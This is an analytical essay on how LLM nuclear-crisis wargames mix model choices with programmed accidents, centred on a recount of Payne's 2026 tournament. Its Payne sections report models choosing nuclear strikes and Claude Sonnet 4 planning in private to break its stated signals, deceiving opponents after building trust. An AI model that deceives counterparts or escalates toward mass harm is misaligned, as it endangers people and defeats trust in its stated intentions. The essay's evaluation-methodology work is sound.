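# Separating an AI agent's disposition from chance in escalation simulations

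## What escalation simulations are and where chance enters them

An escalation simulation is a game in which players govern rival states during a crisis while researchers record how far the conflict escalates. Armed forces and universities have long run such games, known as wargames, with human players. In recent years researchers have also used AI language models as players, to learn whether a model that advised or acted for a government would calm a crisis or inflame it. They usually report how often a given model escalates, attacks, or launches nuclear weapons. Many of these games also include random events, so a war at the end of a run may result from the model's choices, from chance, or from both. Judging the model requires separating its choices from chance.

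### How a turn works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) presents a game that clearly shows the parts of an escalation simulation. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the game's design matters more here than the models' scores.

The game opens with a scenario, a text that describes the world and any recent events. Eight nations, each named after a colour, have conflicting aims. One scenario starts with no triggering event, another starts after one nation has invaded a neighbour, and a third starts after one nation has launched a cyberattack. A game lasts 14 turns, each representing one day. On each turn, every agent (a language model playing one nation) reads the history so far and the latest changes in figures such as military capacity and GDP. It then writes brief private reasoning and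 chooses up to three actions, plus any messages, from a menu of 27 that ranges from trade talks to a full nuclear attack.

The next step is adjudication, which means deciding the results of the players' moves. Here a program adjusts each nation's figures by fixed amounts, so a decision to build up the military adds one point to military capacity. A separate language model, the "world model", summarizes the consequences. The program then reveals all actions at once and adds the new state of the world to the agents' instructions for the next day.

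Researchers need to rank actions by severity to tell whether a game has escalated. In 1965, the American strategist Herman Kahn proposed an escalation ladder with 44 steps, or rungs, of rising conflict. Simulations use shorter ladders, often running from surrender to all-out war. Rivera and colleagues sorted their 27 actions into six classes and gave each class a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, but didn't show the scores to the agents.

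### Policy, disposition, and the action that takes effect

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks an action in each situation. If the rule is random, the policy gives each action a probability. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, comes close to measuring one such probability in isolation. A model advises a nuclear-armed country, Alpha, against an opponent that cannot retaliate. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, so the model makes a single choice in round ten, on a scale from 0 (pass) to 10 (launch). There is no live opponent, umpire, or accident rule. In the version where Alpha is already winning comfortably and does not need a nuclear strike, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of 30 runs of the same English prompt. No single run shows the model's policy in that situation, which is to launch some of the time. The 40% figure is a loose estimate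 of how often, since that result in 30 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 25% to 58%.

A disposition is a stable tendency of the policy across situations, such as readiness to escalate. Touchent also tested positions in which Alpha was level with its opponent or losing badly. In English, GPT-5.2 launched in every run of all three positions, which is decent evidence of a disposition, at least within this family of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when Alpha was losing and in none when it was level or ahead. Someone who saw only the losing position could have wrongly concluded that Opus tends to launch in the other two as well.

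The chosen action is the move the agent selected, and the executed action is the move the simulation carried out. In many games the two are always the same, but they differ when the designer adds an accident, a random event that replaces the chosen action with another. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) uses accidents in a nuclear crisis game between pairs of models. If the log of such a game records only executed actions, accidental moves will look like the agent's choices.

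### Five sources of randomness

**Programmed chance events** come from chance mechanics, the simulation's rules for drawing random events such as an accident or a dice result. A designer knows their exact probabilities. The designer can also replay them, because a computer generates its "random" numbers from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence. Rivera and colleagues used only fixed effects, and wrote that random events, among other features of real crises, would probably have changed their results.

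One source of chance is the agent's own sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, the software converts the scores into probabilities, and a decoder draws one token. Raising a setting called temperature makes lower-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn; at zero, the decoder always takes the top-scoring token. One different token early in the reasoning can lead to a different plan and then a different action. Rivera and colleagues ran most of their agents at temperature 1.0, and acknowledged that this adds noise and may account for some of the rare extreme actions they saw. They suggested pausing a game just before an escalation and rerunning it many times from there to see whether the model escalates consistently.

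If the opponent is also a language model, it too samples its tokens at random, so it can by chance make an aggressive move that puts the agent under test in a position it would not otherwise have faced.

The umpire, which determines the outcome of a move, may be dice, a human referee, or a model. Any of these can produce different outcomes for the same move on different occasions. Rivera and colleagues set their world model to temperature zero, which removes most but perhaps not all of this variation.

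The software that serves a model can produce different text from the same prompt, even at temperature zero. A provider's server processes many customers' requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the chip adds up long lists of numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a very slightly different total. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, that difference can change which one is selected. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified changes in batch size due to varying server load as the main cause.

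Batching rarely changes any given token, but its effect grows over a long answer. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same inputs through a small open model, first alone and then in batches of 32. The top token changed at 62 of 32,640 steps, or 0.19%, and every change occurred where the two leading scores were almost tied. Running the inputs alone a second time changed nothing, so batching caused the changes. When they had a model write out full answers to school mathematics problems, 53.8% of the answers differed somewhere between the two conditions.

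A different token does not always change the agent's decision, so figures for whole verdicts are more useful. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports such figures for security tests of four AI agents. Rerunning with the same seed on a batched server changed between 1.4% and 6.3% of the verdicts, and using a new seed changed between 6.7% and 15.1%. The server's effect is smaller but not negligible, and the usual remedy, sharing a seed between runs, does not reduce it. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) notes this limit for its own simulation, where a shared seed fixes only the simulation's internal draws.

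Switching to different serving software can affect results more. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which that change alone moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. This kind of shift persists across runs, so averaging over more runs on the same software will not remove it.

### Which randomness belongs to the agent

Of the sources of chance in a simulation, only the agent's own sampling is part of its policy. A government that installed Sonnet as an adviser would also get its 40% launch rate. Forcing the decoder to always take the top token would produce a different adviser, one that always or never launches in that position, and wouldn't show how often the original launches. A designer can change the other sources, for example by rewriting the accident rule or replacing the umpire, without changing the probability that the agent picks each action in a given situation.

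In *Luck Is Not Skill*, a study of how to train tool-using agents in unreliable environments, Sakib (2026) writes the result of a run as R(ω, ξ). Here ω, which Sakib calls the schedule, is the full set of random draws the environment uses in one run, and ξ is the policy's own sampling. Environment noise is the variation in outcomes that comes from the simulation's draws and not from the agent. Although ω and ξ are independent, the effect of an environment draw can depend on what the agent has done, since the same accident may be harmless after a mild choice and disastrous after a harsh one.

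Disposition and chance are harder to separate in some cases. The experimenter chooses the temperature, so the policy under test belongs to the model together with its settings and instructions. Rivera and colleagues ran Llama-2-Chat at 0.5 and their other models at 1.0, so their comparison between models is partly a comparison between temperatures. They also gave all eight nations in a game the same model. The opponents' random draws therefore come from copies of the agent under test, but they are still chance for any one nation, and the average over all eight describes how the agent behaves with copies of itself rather than with other agents.

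Serving software is the hardest source of chance to classify because it changes the agent's own words. Hydari and Iqbal class it as extrinsic, outside the sampling step, and that seems right. Whether a token changes depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, not on the crisis or the model's disposition.

### Deliberate, inadvertent, and accidental escalation

Strategists made a similar distinction long before language models existed. *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study for the US Air Force by Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, identifies three ways a conflict escalates.

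- Deliberate escalation occurs when a state knowingly crosses a threshold because it expects to gain, as Germany did with unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War.
- Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state means to act but does not realise that its opponent will see the act as crossing a line. In 1950 United Nations forces advanced into North Korea without grasping that this would bring China into the war.
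- Accidental escalation follows from something that nobody in command intended, such as a navigation error or a subordinate acting without orders.

The programmed accidents in a simulation imitate only accidental escalation. Inadvertent escalation needs no random draw. It happens when the agent chooses an action, the simulation executes it as chosen, and the opponent reacts more strongly than the agent foresaw. That misjudgement comes from the agent's policy, even if the agent wrote in its reasoning that it wanted peace.

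Real episodes often combine the types. On 24 August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake. Britain responded by bombing Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. The sequence began with an accident but continued through deliberate choices, so chance explains only part of it.

Morgan and colleagues also call the ladder a misleading image, because "you cannot fall up a ladder", whereas states do escalate conflicts by accident. They add that accidental de-escalation is almost unheard of, which gives designers a reason to write accident rules that only make actions more escalatory.

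Designers include accidents to simulate what the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz called friction in *On War* (1832), meaning the mishaps, delays, and garbled orders that make simple things difficult in a real war. An agent that copes only when subordinates carry out every order exactly would be a poor adviser in a crisis, and designers cannot detect that weakness in a game without mishaps.

*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, accepts that incidents can escalate a crisis but argues that truly inadvertent wars, which break out without policymakers' authorisation, are rare. A simulation rule that lets one accident turn a limited action into all-out war therefore probably gives chance more power than it has had in history.

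### A toy game

A very small game makes the problem easy to calculate. It has no opponent, umpire, or server. Its escalation ladder has five rungs, numbered 0 to 4, and rung 4 is war. The agent chooses one rung, an accident raises that choice by one rung with probability 0.1, and the game ends.

Two agents play it. Cautious always chooses rung 2. Bold chooses rung 2 or rung 3 with equal probability. Neither ever chooses war.

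| | Rung 2 | Rung 3 | Rung 4 (war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, chosen | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cautious, executed | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Bold, chosen | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Bold, executed | 45% | 50% | 5% |

Bold reaches war only if it chooses rung 3 and an accident follows, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Cautious cannot reach war. Both can end on rung 3, but Cautious gets there only through an accident, whereas Bold chose the rung in nine out of ten of the cases where it ends there.

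Suppose a researcher runs 21 games with each agent, the number in Payne's tournament, and counts wars. The probability that Bold gets through all 21 without a war is 0.95^21, or about 34%, so in roughly one such study out of three, Bold would look exactly as safe as Cautious. The researcher would need 59 games to have a 95% chance of seeing Bold go to war at least once. Comparing the agents' chosen actions would reveal the difference much sooner, because the probability that Bold picks rung 2 in all 21 games is about one in two million.

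## How an accident rule changed the results of one nuclear crisis study

In February 2026 Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, published the results of a tournament in which language models led rival nuclear powers. According to the results table, GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games. Both times the model had chosen a lower rung of the ladder, and an accident rule, harsher than the one in the toy game, replaced that choice with the top rung.

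### The game and its rule

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games. Each pair of models played six, and each model played one against a copy of itself. State A starts as the aggressor and State B defends. On each turn, a model assesses the situation, forecasts the opponent's next move, and rates the risk of miscalculation. It then issues a signal of what it intends to do and picks an action, which may differ from the signal. Both sides act at the same time. The side with the higher action gains territory, and a lead of five points wins the game outright. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

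The ladder has 30 options, with values from −95 for complete surrender to 1000 for strategic nuclear war. The models receive verbal descriptions of the options but not their values. The accident rule applies to any choice valued at 125 or more, the point at which a state announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. The probability of an accident is 5% if the model rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10% if medium, and 15% if high. An accident always raises the action by one to three rungs. The model whose action was raised receives a notice that the escalation was unintended, but the opponent receives only the executed action.

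Only ten rungs lie at or above 125, so a jump of three covers a lot of ground.

| Chosen action | Value | What an accident can turn it into |
|---|---|---|
| Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration | 125 | 175, 250 or 350 |
| Move tactical nuclear weapons forward | 175 | 250, 350 or 450 |
| Nuclear test as a demonstration | 250 | 350, 450 or 575 |
| Threaten the opponent's forces | 350 | 450, 575 or 725 |
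| Tactical nuclear strike on a military target | 450 | 575, 725 or 850 |
| Nuclear attack on a base in the homeland | 575 | 725, 850 or 950 |
| Multiple tactical strikes | 725 | 850, 950 or 1000 |
| Threaten major cities and demand surrender | 850 | 950 or 1000 |
| Prepare a strategic strike, with a last warning | 950 | 1000 |
| Attack the capital and population centres | 1000 | no higher rung |

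A model that chooses 350 has only made a threat, but any accident from that level results in a nuclear strike. An accident from 725 or higher can result in all-out war.

The accident rate depends on the model's own risk rating, so accidents in this game are not purely environment noise. Suppose two models choose the same action in the same position, but one rates the risk high and the other rates it low. The first is three times as likely to have an accident. Over many turns, its executed actions will look more aggressive, even though the two models differ only in their risk ratings.

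### Forty-six accidents

The rule changed 46 actions across 18 of the 21 games, 34 by State A and 12 by State B. Payne attributes the imbalance to the aggressor's more frequent use of nuclear-level actions. The paper splits the accidents by side but not by model, so a reader cannot tell which model they affected most.

Forty-six accidents is a high count for the stated probabilities. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions that were followed by another turn, in which the opponent's response could be observed. The last turn of each game adds at most two more, so the total lies between 268 and 310. The rule would have produced about 13 accidents if the models had rated the risk as low every time, about 27 to 31 if they had always rated it as medium, and between 40 and 47 if they had always rated it as high. With medium ratings throughout, a count of 46 or more would occur less than 1% of the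 time.

Either the models rated the risk high on nearly every nuclear turn, or the program produced accidents more often than the stated rates imply. The first explanation is quite plausible for a game about nuclear crises. Payne put the code and full results online, including logs of each model's risk ratings, so counting the high ratings could show which explanation is right.

The main text describes accidents as having a "small probability", which understates their effect. Accidents altered only 7% of the 658 actions in the tournament, but about one in six of the nuclear-level actions, which are the ones readers care about.

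### The results, recounted by chosen action

Payne reports in how many games each model reached each nuclear threshold. The published figures must count executed actions, since GPT-5.2 could not otherwise have a strategic war rate of 14%. Each model has 14 entries because its game against itself counts once for each side.

| | 450 or above, executed | 850 or above, executed | 1000, executed | 1000, chosen |
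|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2 of 14 (14%) | 0 of 14 |

In the last two columns, GPT-5.2 goes from the model most prone to all-out war to one that never chose it. Gemini's single case remains in the recount because it was deliberate. With so few games, a difference between zero cases and one is weak evidence about any model, so the recount does not establish a new ranking either.

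One of GPT-5.2's accidents came in the First Strike Fear scenario, where it chose 950 against Gemini and the program raised the action by one rung. The other came on turn 19 of the Regime Survival scenario, also against Gemini. GPT-5.2 chose 725, and only the largest possible jump could have raised that to 1000.

Gemini's deliberate strike came on turn 4 of a First Strike Fear game against GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2's accident in that scenario came on turn 5. If both happened in the same game, as seems likely from the turn numbers, GPT-5.2 chose 950 just after its opponent launched an all-out nuclear attack. The tournament would then contain two games with a strategic nuclear war, not three.

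GPT-5.2 was still not peaceful after the recount. Its choice of 950 is higher than anything Claude did, and 725 already means several nuclear strikes. The paper's main finding about GPT-5.2, that it escalated much further when it faced a deadline, also still holds. The median of its highest action per game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. Replacing the two accidental 1000s with the choices behind them lowers the median with a deadline to about 790, assuming GPT-5.2 had gone no higher earlier in those games. Other accidents may have inflated some of the remaining figures, but probably not enough to account for such a large difference.

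Two other findings do not depend on accidents. An action must already be at 125 before the rule can change it, so accidents cannot have increased the number of games with nuclear signalling. Accidents also cannot explain why no model chose any of the eight conciliatory options, from a symbolic concession to complete surrender, in the tournament.

Claude's record of no strategic wars may be partly due to luck. Payne reports that Claude reached exactly 850 on ten occasions, and an accident of two or three rungs from there results in strategic war. If Claude chose 850 each time and the three jump sizes were equally likely, the chance of at least one accidental strategic war was between 29% and 65%, depending on Claude's risk ratings. If one of the accident draws had gone the other way, the published table would have shown a strategic war for Claude too, with no change in its behaviour.

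### Where the paper mixes choices with accidents

Payne discloses both of GPT-5.2's accidents in a chart caption, the main discussion of nuclear use, and an appendix. In both cases, GPT-5.2 chose to stop short of the top rung while facing defeat, and Payne takes this as a sign that its safety training still constrained it under pressure. Two choices are weak evidence for a claim about training, but the argument is at least based on what the model chose.

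Elsewhere the paper does not separate what a model chose from what an accident produced. Payne argues that Claude's refusal to go past 850 was learned, on the grounds that Gemini and GPT-5.2 both "proved willing to reach 1000". GPT-5.2 never chose 1000, so only Gemini's one choice supports the contrast. The conclusion still describes GPT-5.2 as a hawk "willing to employ strategic nuclear weapons". Four footnotes state that GPT-5.2 "chose" strategic nuclear war, three of them about the Regime Survival game. Other footnotes about the same turn correctly give its choice as 725.

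Payne's most revealing error is in a passage on deception, which lists GPT-5.2's last three turns in the Regime Survival game to show how it built a reputation for restraint and then exploited it. The entry for turn 19 reads "Signal 725, Action 1000 (struck)". But GPT-5.2 had both signalled and chosen 725, and the accident raised the action to 1000. Choosing 725 was still a sharp break with its earlier restraint, since it had acted at only 80 on the turn before.

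If Payne calculated the tournament's deception figures in the same way, accidents have inflated those too. Payne reports that Claude's action exceeded its signal by 50 points or more about 18% of the time, compared with 24% for Gemini and 10% for GPT-5.2. Given the approximate number of moves each model made, those rates amount to roughly 105 cases. Every possible accident adds at least 50 points, so as many as 46 of the 105 could be accidents.

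The same problem affects the claim that Claude built trust at low stakes and broke it at high stakes. Claude's actions exceeded its signals in 3% of cases below 200, but in 60% to 70% of cases above that. An accident rule that starts at 125 would produce some of this pattern by itself. If Claude signals 175, chooses 175, and an accident raises the action to 350, this appears in a table of executed actions as a broken promise at the higher level.

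But accidents cannot explain the whole pattern. In one game Claude signalled 175 and acted at 850, which is six rungs higher, and an accident can account for at most three of those rungs. Claude also planned in its private rationales to exceed its signals. The deception was therefore real, though the published rates probably exaggerate it.

### What counts as nuclear use

The paper's most quoted figure is that tactical nuclear use occurred in 95% of games (20 of 21). Payne counts any action valued at 450 or more as tactical nuclear use. That range includes 850 and 950, which are threats to destroy cities and don't themselves involve a detonation. Claude treated 850 as a threat, writing in one game that it was "staying below actual nuclear use".

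Another rule of the game limits how much this matters. A threat at 850 or 950 gains little territory unless one side has already used nuclear weapons in that game, and Payne notes that states made such threats without prior use three times. At most three of the 20 games can therefore have been counted because of threats alone. At least 17 games, or 81% of all those played, included an actual nuclear strike.

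Some of those strikes may have been accidents, since an accident can turn a choice of 175, 250 or 350 into a strike. The published tables do not show how often this happened. GPT-5.2 reached the 450 threshold in only one of its games without a deadline and went no higher, and an accident can easily produce that value. Still, many of the strikes were clearly deliberate, because the models wrote out their reasons for them. A recount would probably give a figure somewhat below 95%, which would still be alarming.

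The figure also describes games rather than models, and a game counts if either side crosses the threshold. Counted individually, 32 of the 42 players (76%) crossed it.

### Why more games would not cancel the accidents

Random errors often matter less as a study grows, because errors in one direction offset errors in the other. That cannot happen here, since every accident makes the action more severe. Let *C* be the value of the chosen action, *E* the value of the executed action, and *J* the jump that an accident adds:

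*E* = *C* + *J*

*J* is zero when there is no accident and positive when there is one, so its average is always above zero. Suppose a model chooses 350 and has a 10% chance of an accident. If the three jump sizes of 100, 225 and 375 points are equally likely, the average jump is about 233 points, and the average executed action is about 23 points above 350. A tournament of 21,000 games would give a very precise estimate of that inflated average, but would not remove the inflation.

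The distortion is worse for figures that record whether a model ever crossed a threshold during a game. Suppose a model threatens at 350 and never chooses to go further. With a 10% accident rate, it has a 41% chance of a recorded nuclear strike after five such turns and a 65% chance after ten. The chance approaches 100% as the game gets longer, even though the model never chooses to strike. Making accidents lower an action as often as they raise it would not solve this problem, because downward jumps don't reduce the highest rung already reached in a game.

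A recount by chosen action removes the direct effect of accidents, but not their effect on the rest of the game. Each model sees a panel of its opponent's signals and "chosen" actions from the last five turns, which lists accidents as choices. If the gap between signal and action is large enough, the program also stores it as a betrayal, which fades by about 15% per turn and can influence the other model for ten turns or more. Some of the deliberate escalation in the tournament was therefore probably a response to accidents, and the recount may not show what the models would have chosen in games without them.

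### The case for the rule

Payne included accidents in the nuclear crisis game to learn whether a model would explain an unintended escalation to its opponent, and whether the opponent could distinguish an accident from an attack. Both abilities mattered in the Cuban Missile Crisis, so they are worth testing. Accidents in the game only escalate, which is reasonable because an accident is unlikely to calm a real crisis. Errors in both directions would be easier to average out, but less realistic.

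Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, who both study wargames, defend the study more broadly in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They call it "thoughtful and more carefully caveated" than most of the headlines about it, and they think its many turns make it better than tests in which a model makes a single decision. But they think games between language models provide evidence about language models and very little about how humans would behave in a crisis. If they are right, separating choices from accidents matters even more, because an accident written into the program isn't evidence about how models or humans behave.

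The defence is weakest for accidents that end the game. Both of GPT-5.2's accidental wars came on the final turn, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain what had happened, and Gemini had no chance to judge whether the attack was intended. These accidents tested neither of the abilities Payne wanted to study, yet they produced the two most extreme results recorded for GPT-5.2. Payne could have barred accidents from reaching 1000 and kept nearly all of the test's value.

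The accident may not have helped GPT-5.2 win. Payne writes that, in each turn, the program moves territory before it resolves accidents. If the code follows that order, the accident on turn 19 changed the recorded action but not that turn's score, and GPT-5.2's own choice of 725 decided the result. Replaying the turn without the accident would test this.

### How the accidents became the models' mistakes

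Press coverage added to the confusion by wrongly attributing the accidents to the models' decisions. Accidents occurred in 86% of games, and in each accident the program replaced the action the model had chosen with a different one. TechSpot reported these as games in which the AIs "chose actions that exceeded what their own reasoning described as appropriate". Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* made a similar error, attributing the same 86% to "miscalculations" in the fog of war.

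Payne's wording may have contributed. The main text describes an accident as "an escalation above that intended by the actors", which sounds like a blunder to anyone who has not read how the rule works. *Shall we play a game?* (Payne, 2026), a summary for general readers, says that strategic nuclear war happened "a couple of times by accident, just once as a deliberate choice". That is accurate, but a reader could easily take "by accident" to mean that the models made a mistake. Earlier in the summary, Payne describes how GPT-5.2 annihilated an unsuspecting Gemini and quotes Gemini's forecast from turn 19 of the Regime Survival game, but does not mention there that the program had raised GPT-5.2's choice by three rungs. The forecast was badly wrong even without that increase, since Gemini expected a conventional attack and GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes.

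King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), did not mention the accidents. It said that GPT-5.2 had in some cases "climbed to the highest nuclear thresholds" under a deadline. The 95% in the headline refers to games in which both sides made nuclear signals, but further down the page the same percentage refers to tactical nuclear use. Both figures come from the paper. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave only the second, reporting that nuclear weapons "were used" in 95% of the games, although some of those cases may have been only threats.

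Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* described nuclear escalation as "unavoidable" in nearly every scenario. The models couldn't prevent accidents once they had chosen a nuclear-level action, but they could have chosen a lower level of escalation on any turn, so "unavoidable" fits only the accidents.

A public register of AI risks also lists the study. The entry, OECD's *AI Models Consistently Escalate to Nuclear War in Simulated Military Scenarios* (2026), which contains AI-generated text, classifies the study as evidence of a hazard because of the models' "demonstrated willingness to escalate to nuclear use". The models' own written reasons support that description for tactical strikes, but only Gemini demonstrated a willingness to escalate to strategic nuclear war, on one turn of one game.

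## How wargame umpires handle chance

Armed forces have argued for two centuries over how much of a wargame to leave to luck. Prussian officers in the 1820s used dice to decide simulated fights, and by the 1870s some of their successors had stopped using them. The people who run wargames have developed ways to avoid mistaking a lucky result for a good decision, and designers of AI simulations can copy most of these methods with little effort.

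The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) lists four forms of adjudication: rigid, free, semi-rigid, and consensual, where players and umpires agree on the result. These differ in how far the umpire may depart from written rules. Turnitsa's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (2016) treats chance as a separate dimension. In AI games, for example, fixed rules govern both the numerical effects in Rivera and colleagues' game, which involve no chance, and the accidents in Payne's, which are entirely random.

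### Rigid adjudication

In 1824 a Prussian lieutenant, Georg von Reisswitz, published the rules of a wargame his father had begun developing. The chief of the general staff saw a demonstration and recommended the game to the whole army.

Each turn represented two minutes of battle. The players gave written orders to the umpire, who moved blocks across a detailed map and showed each side only the troops it could see. When units fought, the umpire worked out the odds from the rules, then rolled whichever of five specially marked dice matched those odds to get the result.

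Under this system, two commanders who give the same order in the same position face the same odds, whoever the umpire is. Anyone who knows the rules can check the ruling. Computer simulations use the same method but are harder for players to check because, according to an article on opanalytics.ca, players see only a user interface and not the algorithms and data behind it.

Rigid rules also need data. Reisswitz could draw on firing trials of muskets and cannon, but nobody has a comparable record of nuclear crises. In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) gives regional nuclear conflict as an example of a subject where the usual methods produce unreliable results. Payne's accident rates are therefore design choices, though guesses set out in a table look as authoritative as measurements.

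### Free and semi-rigid adjudication

By the 1870s many umpires had moved from tables to judgement because the rules were too slow for realistic operations, according to *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), a study that applies wargaming practice to AI judges. In this method, called free adjudication, the umpire reads both sides' orders, considers the terrain and the timing, and announces what happens. Its best-known advocate was Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian officer whose version of the game, published in 1876, had no dice or tables.

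A good umpire can quickly decide outcomes by judgment, even for moves that no table covers. The umpire can still include mishaps, such as a collapsed bridge or a lost message. But nobody else knows how likely a mishap was, and the umpire may not either, so an analyst has no probability with which to separate the player's decision from bad luck.

The method also gives one person enormous power, because everyone must accept the umpire's ruling on what happens when a commander attempts something. Downes-Martin argues that umpires are the dominant players, and that wargames go wrong when designers assume they are impartial controllers. Downes-Martin's remedy, as Epstein reports it, is to analyse the umpires' behaviour in the same way as the players'.

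Semi-rigid adjudication is a compromise between fixed rules and the umpire's judgment. The umpire first works out the result by the rules, with dice if the rules call for them, and may then change it. This allows the umpire to correct absurd results, but it also lets the umpire's preferences affect the outcome. Suppose a table gives a one in ten chance of disaster. If the umpire overrules half of the disasters and changes no other results, the chance falls to one in twenty, and the table no longer shows the real odds.

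### Matrix games, where arguments set the odds

Matrix games suit subjects that have no results tables, such as diplomacy. A player proposes an action and gives several specific reasons why it would succeed. The other players may give reasons why it would fail. After a short discussion, the umpire weighs the arguments and decides the result, often by setting odds and rolling dice.

Epstein used a game that calculates the chance of success by formula. A player states a probability of success, say 60%, and the program converts it into a target of 9 or higher on a 20-sided die, which 12 of the 20 faces meet. Each argument in favour adds one to the roll and each argument against subtracts one, with the net change limited to three. With three arguments for and one against, a roll of 7 is enough, so the chance of success rises to 70%.

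Across 378 logged actions, the scripted players claimed an average success rate of 58.5%, but this formula's modifiers for arguments and resources raised it to 74.3%. A player who thinks of more arguments gets better odds, so the results partly measure skill at debate. This is a drawback in any game and a serious one when the players are language models, which can easily produce plausible arguments.

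In professional games, Tom Mouat, a British wargaming instructor, usually prefers to have everyone estimate the odds privately and reveal their estimates at the same moment, which stops a senior officer from swaying the rest. In a group of fewer than about 20, the umpire uses the median, so that one extreme guess has little effect. The umpire also records how much the estimates varied, because disagreement about the odds is a finding too.

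Matrix games make it easier to separate decisions from luck because the odds are set as a number before each roll, and the umpire only has to write it down.

### One engagement, worked out both ways

Some umpires avoid dice by using the expected value, the average result over many rolls. Suppose a coastal battery fires four missiles at a frigate, and each missile has an independent 25% chance of hitting. One hit damages the ship, and two or more sink it.

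If four missiles are fired at a frigate and each has a 25% chance of hitting, an umpire who uses expected values multiplies 4 by 0.25 and announces one hit. The frigate survives with some damage every time anyone plays the engagement.

If an umpire uses dice to resolve an attack by four missiles, each with a 25% chance of hitting, they roll once for each missile. The probability that all four miss is 0.75⁴, or 32%. The probability of exactly one hit is 4 × 0.25 × 0.75³, or 42%.

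| Hits | Probability | What happens to the frigate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | Unharmed |
| 1 | 42% | Damaged |
| 2 or more | 26% | Sunk |

One hit is the most likely result, but it occurs less than half the time, and an umpire who uses expected values never sinks the ship. If three frigates make the same passage, each against four missiles, all three survive under that umpire, but at least one sinks in about 60% of games played with dice.

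The umpire averaged the hits before looking up the damage, and so got a loss of zero ships per passage when the average loss is 0.26. Averaging too early causes the same error in any game with a threshold, and escalation games have several, including the point at which a crisis turns nuclear.

Expected values are good for comparing plans because any difference between two captains' results comes from their decisions. But a player who notices that four missiles always produce one hit can run past the battery without fear, so the umpire never learns whether that player would accept a one-in-four risk of losing the ship.

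Dice force players to plan for bad luck, but a single roll doesn't show the odds. If two captains give the same order, the one whose ship gets through unharmed may decide that the passage is safe, while the one who loses the ship may look reckless to the rest of the staff. The handbook suggests that analysts show the umpire a spread of outcomes, typically the best, worst and most likely cases, which for the frigate would be "unharmed", "sunk" and "damaged". This is better than an average alone, but it leaves out how likely the worst case is. An umpire can do better by rolling one result for the players and recording the probability of every outcome for the analysts.

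### The Japanese game before Midway

The most famous dispute over a dice result arose in early May 1942, when Japanese naval officers aboard the battleship *Yamato* rehearsed their coming operations, including the capture of Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Matome Ugaki, chief of staff of the Combined Fleet, presided.

During the Midway game, American land-based bombers attacked the Japanese carriers. The umpire, Lieutenant Commander Masatake Okumiya, rolled dice according to the rules and found that the bombers had scored nine hits and sunk two carriers, *Akagi* and *Kaga*. Ugaki overruled him and reduced the hits to three. *Kaga* still sank, but *Akagi* escaped with slight damage. *Kaga* reappeared in the next part of the game, which covered operations in the South Pacific. A month later, in the real battle, Japan lost *Akagi*, *Kaga* and two more carriers.

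Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) treats Ugaki's reduction of nine hits to three more sympathetically than many retellings, which call it cheating that concealed a coming disaster. Land-based bombers were unlikely to score nine hits on moving ships. In the real battle, aircraft from Midway attacked the carriers repeatedly without hitting one, so even three hits was too high a forecast. Dive bombers from American carriers did the fatal damage.

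The more serious failure was in planning for those American carriers. According to a postwar account by Okumiya and Mitsuo Fuchida, a naval aviator, someone asked during the games what the Japanese carriers would do if an American carrier force appeared on their flank while they were attacking Midway. The staff officer answered so vaguely that there seemed to be no plan, and Ugaki himself urged the staff to think about it. Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully, in *Shattered Sword* (2005), see the games largely as a formality for an operation that the fleet's commander, Admiral Yamamoto, had already settled on. They also show that Fuchida is unreliable on important points about the battle, so the story calls for some caution, although Okumiya was describing his own dice roll.

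Ugaki was probably right about the bombers but wrong to discard the result. Even an unlikely roll can be useful, in this case for exploring how the operation would continue after the loss of two carriers. He could have let the result stand and played on, or played both versions. Bringing *Kaga* back is much harder to defend, since it had sunk even under his own reduced ruling.

The UK handbook calls steering results towards the average "moderation" and allows it for some purposes, such as meeting a training objective. But it warns that moderation can easily lead people to disregard conclusions about how vulnerable a plan is to bad luck.

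### Keeping the order separate from the result

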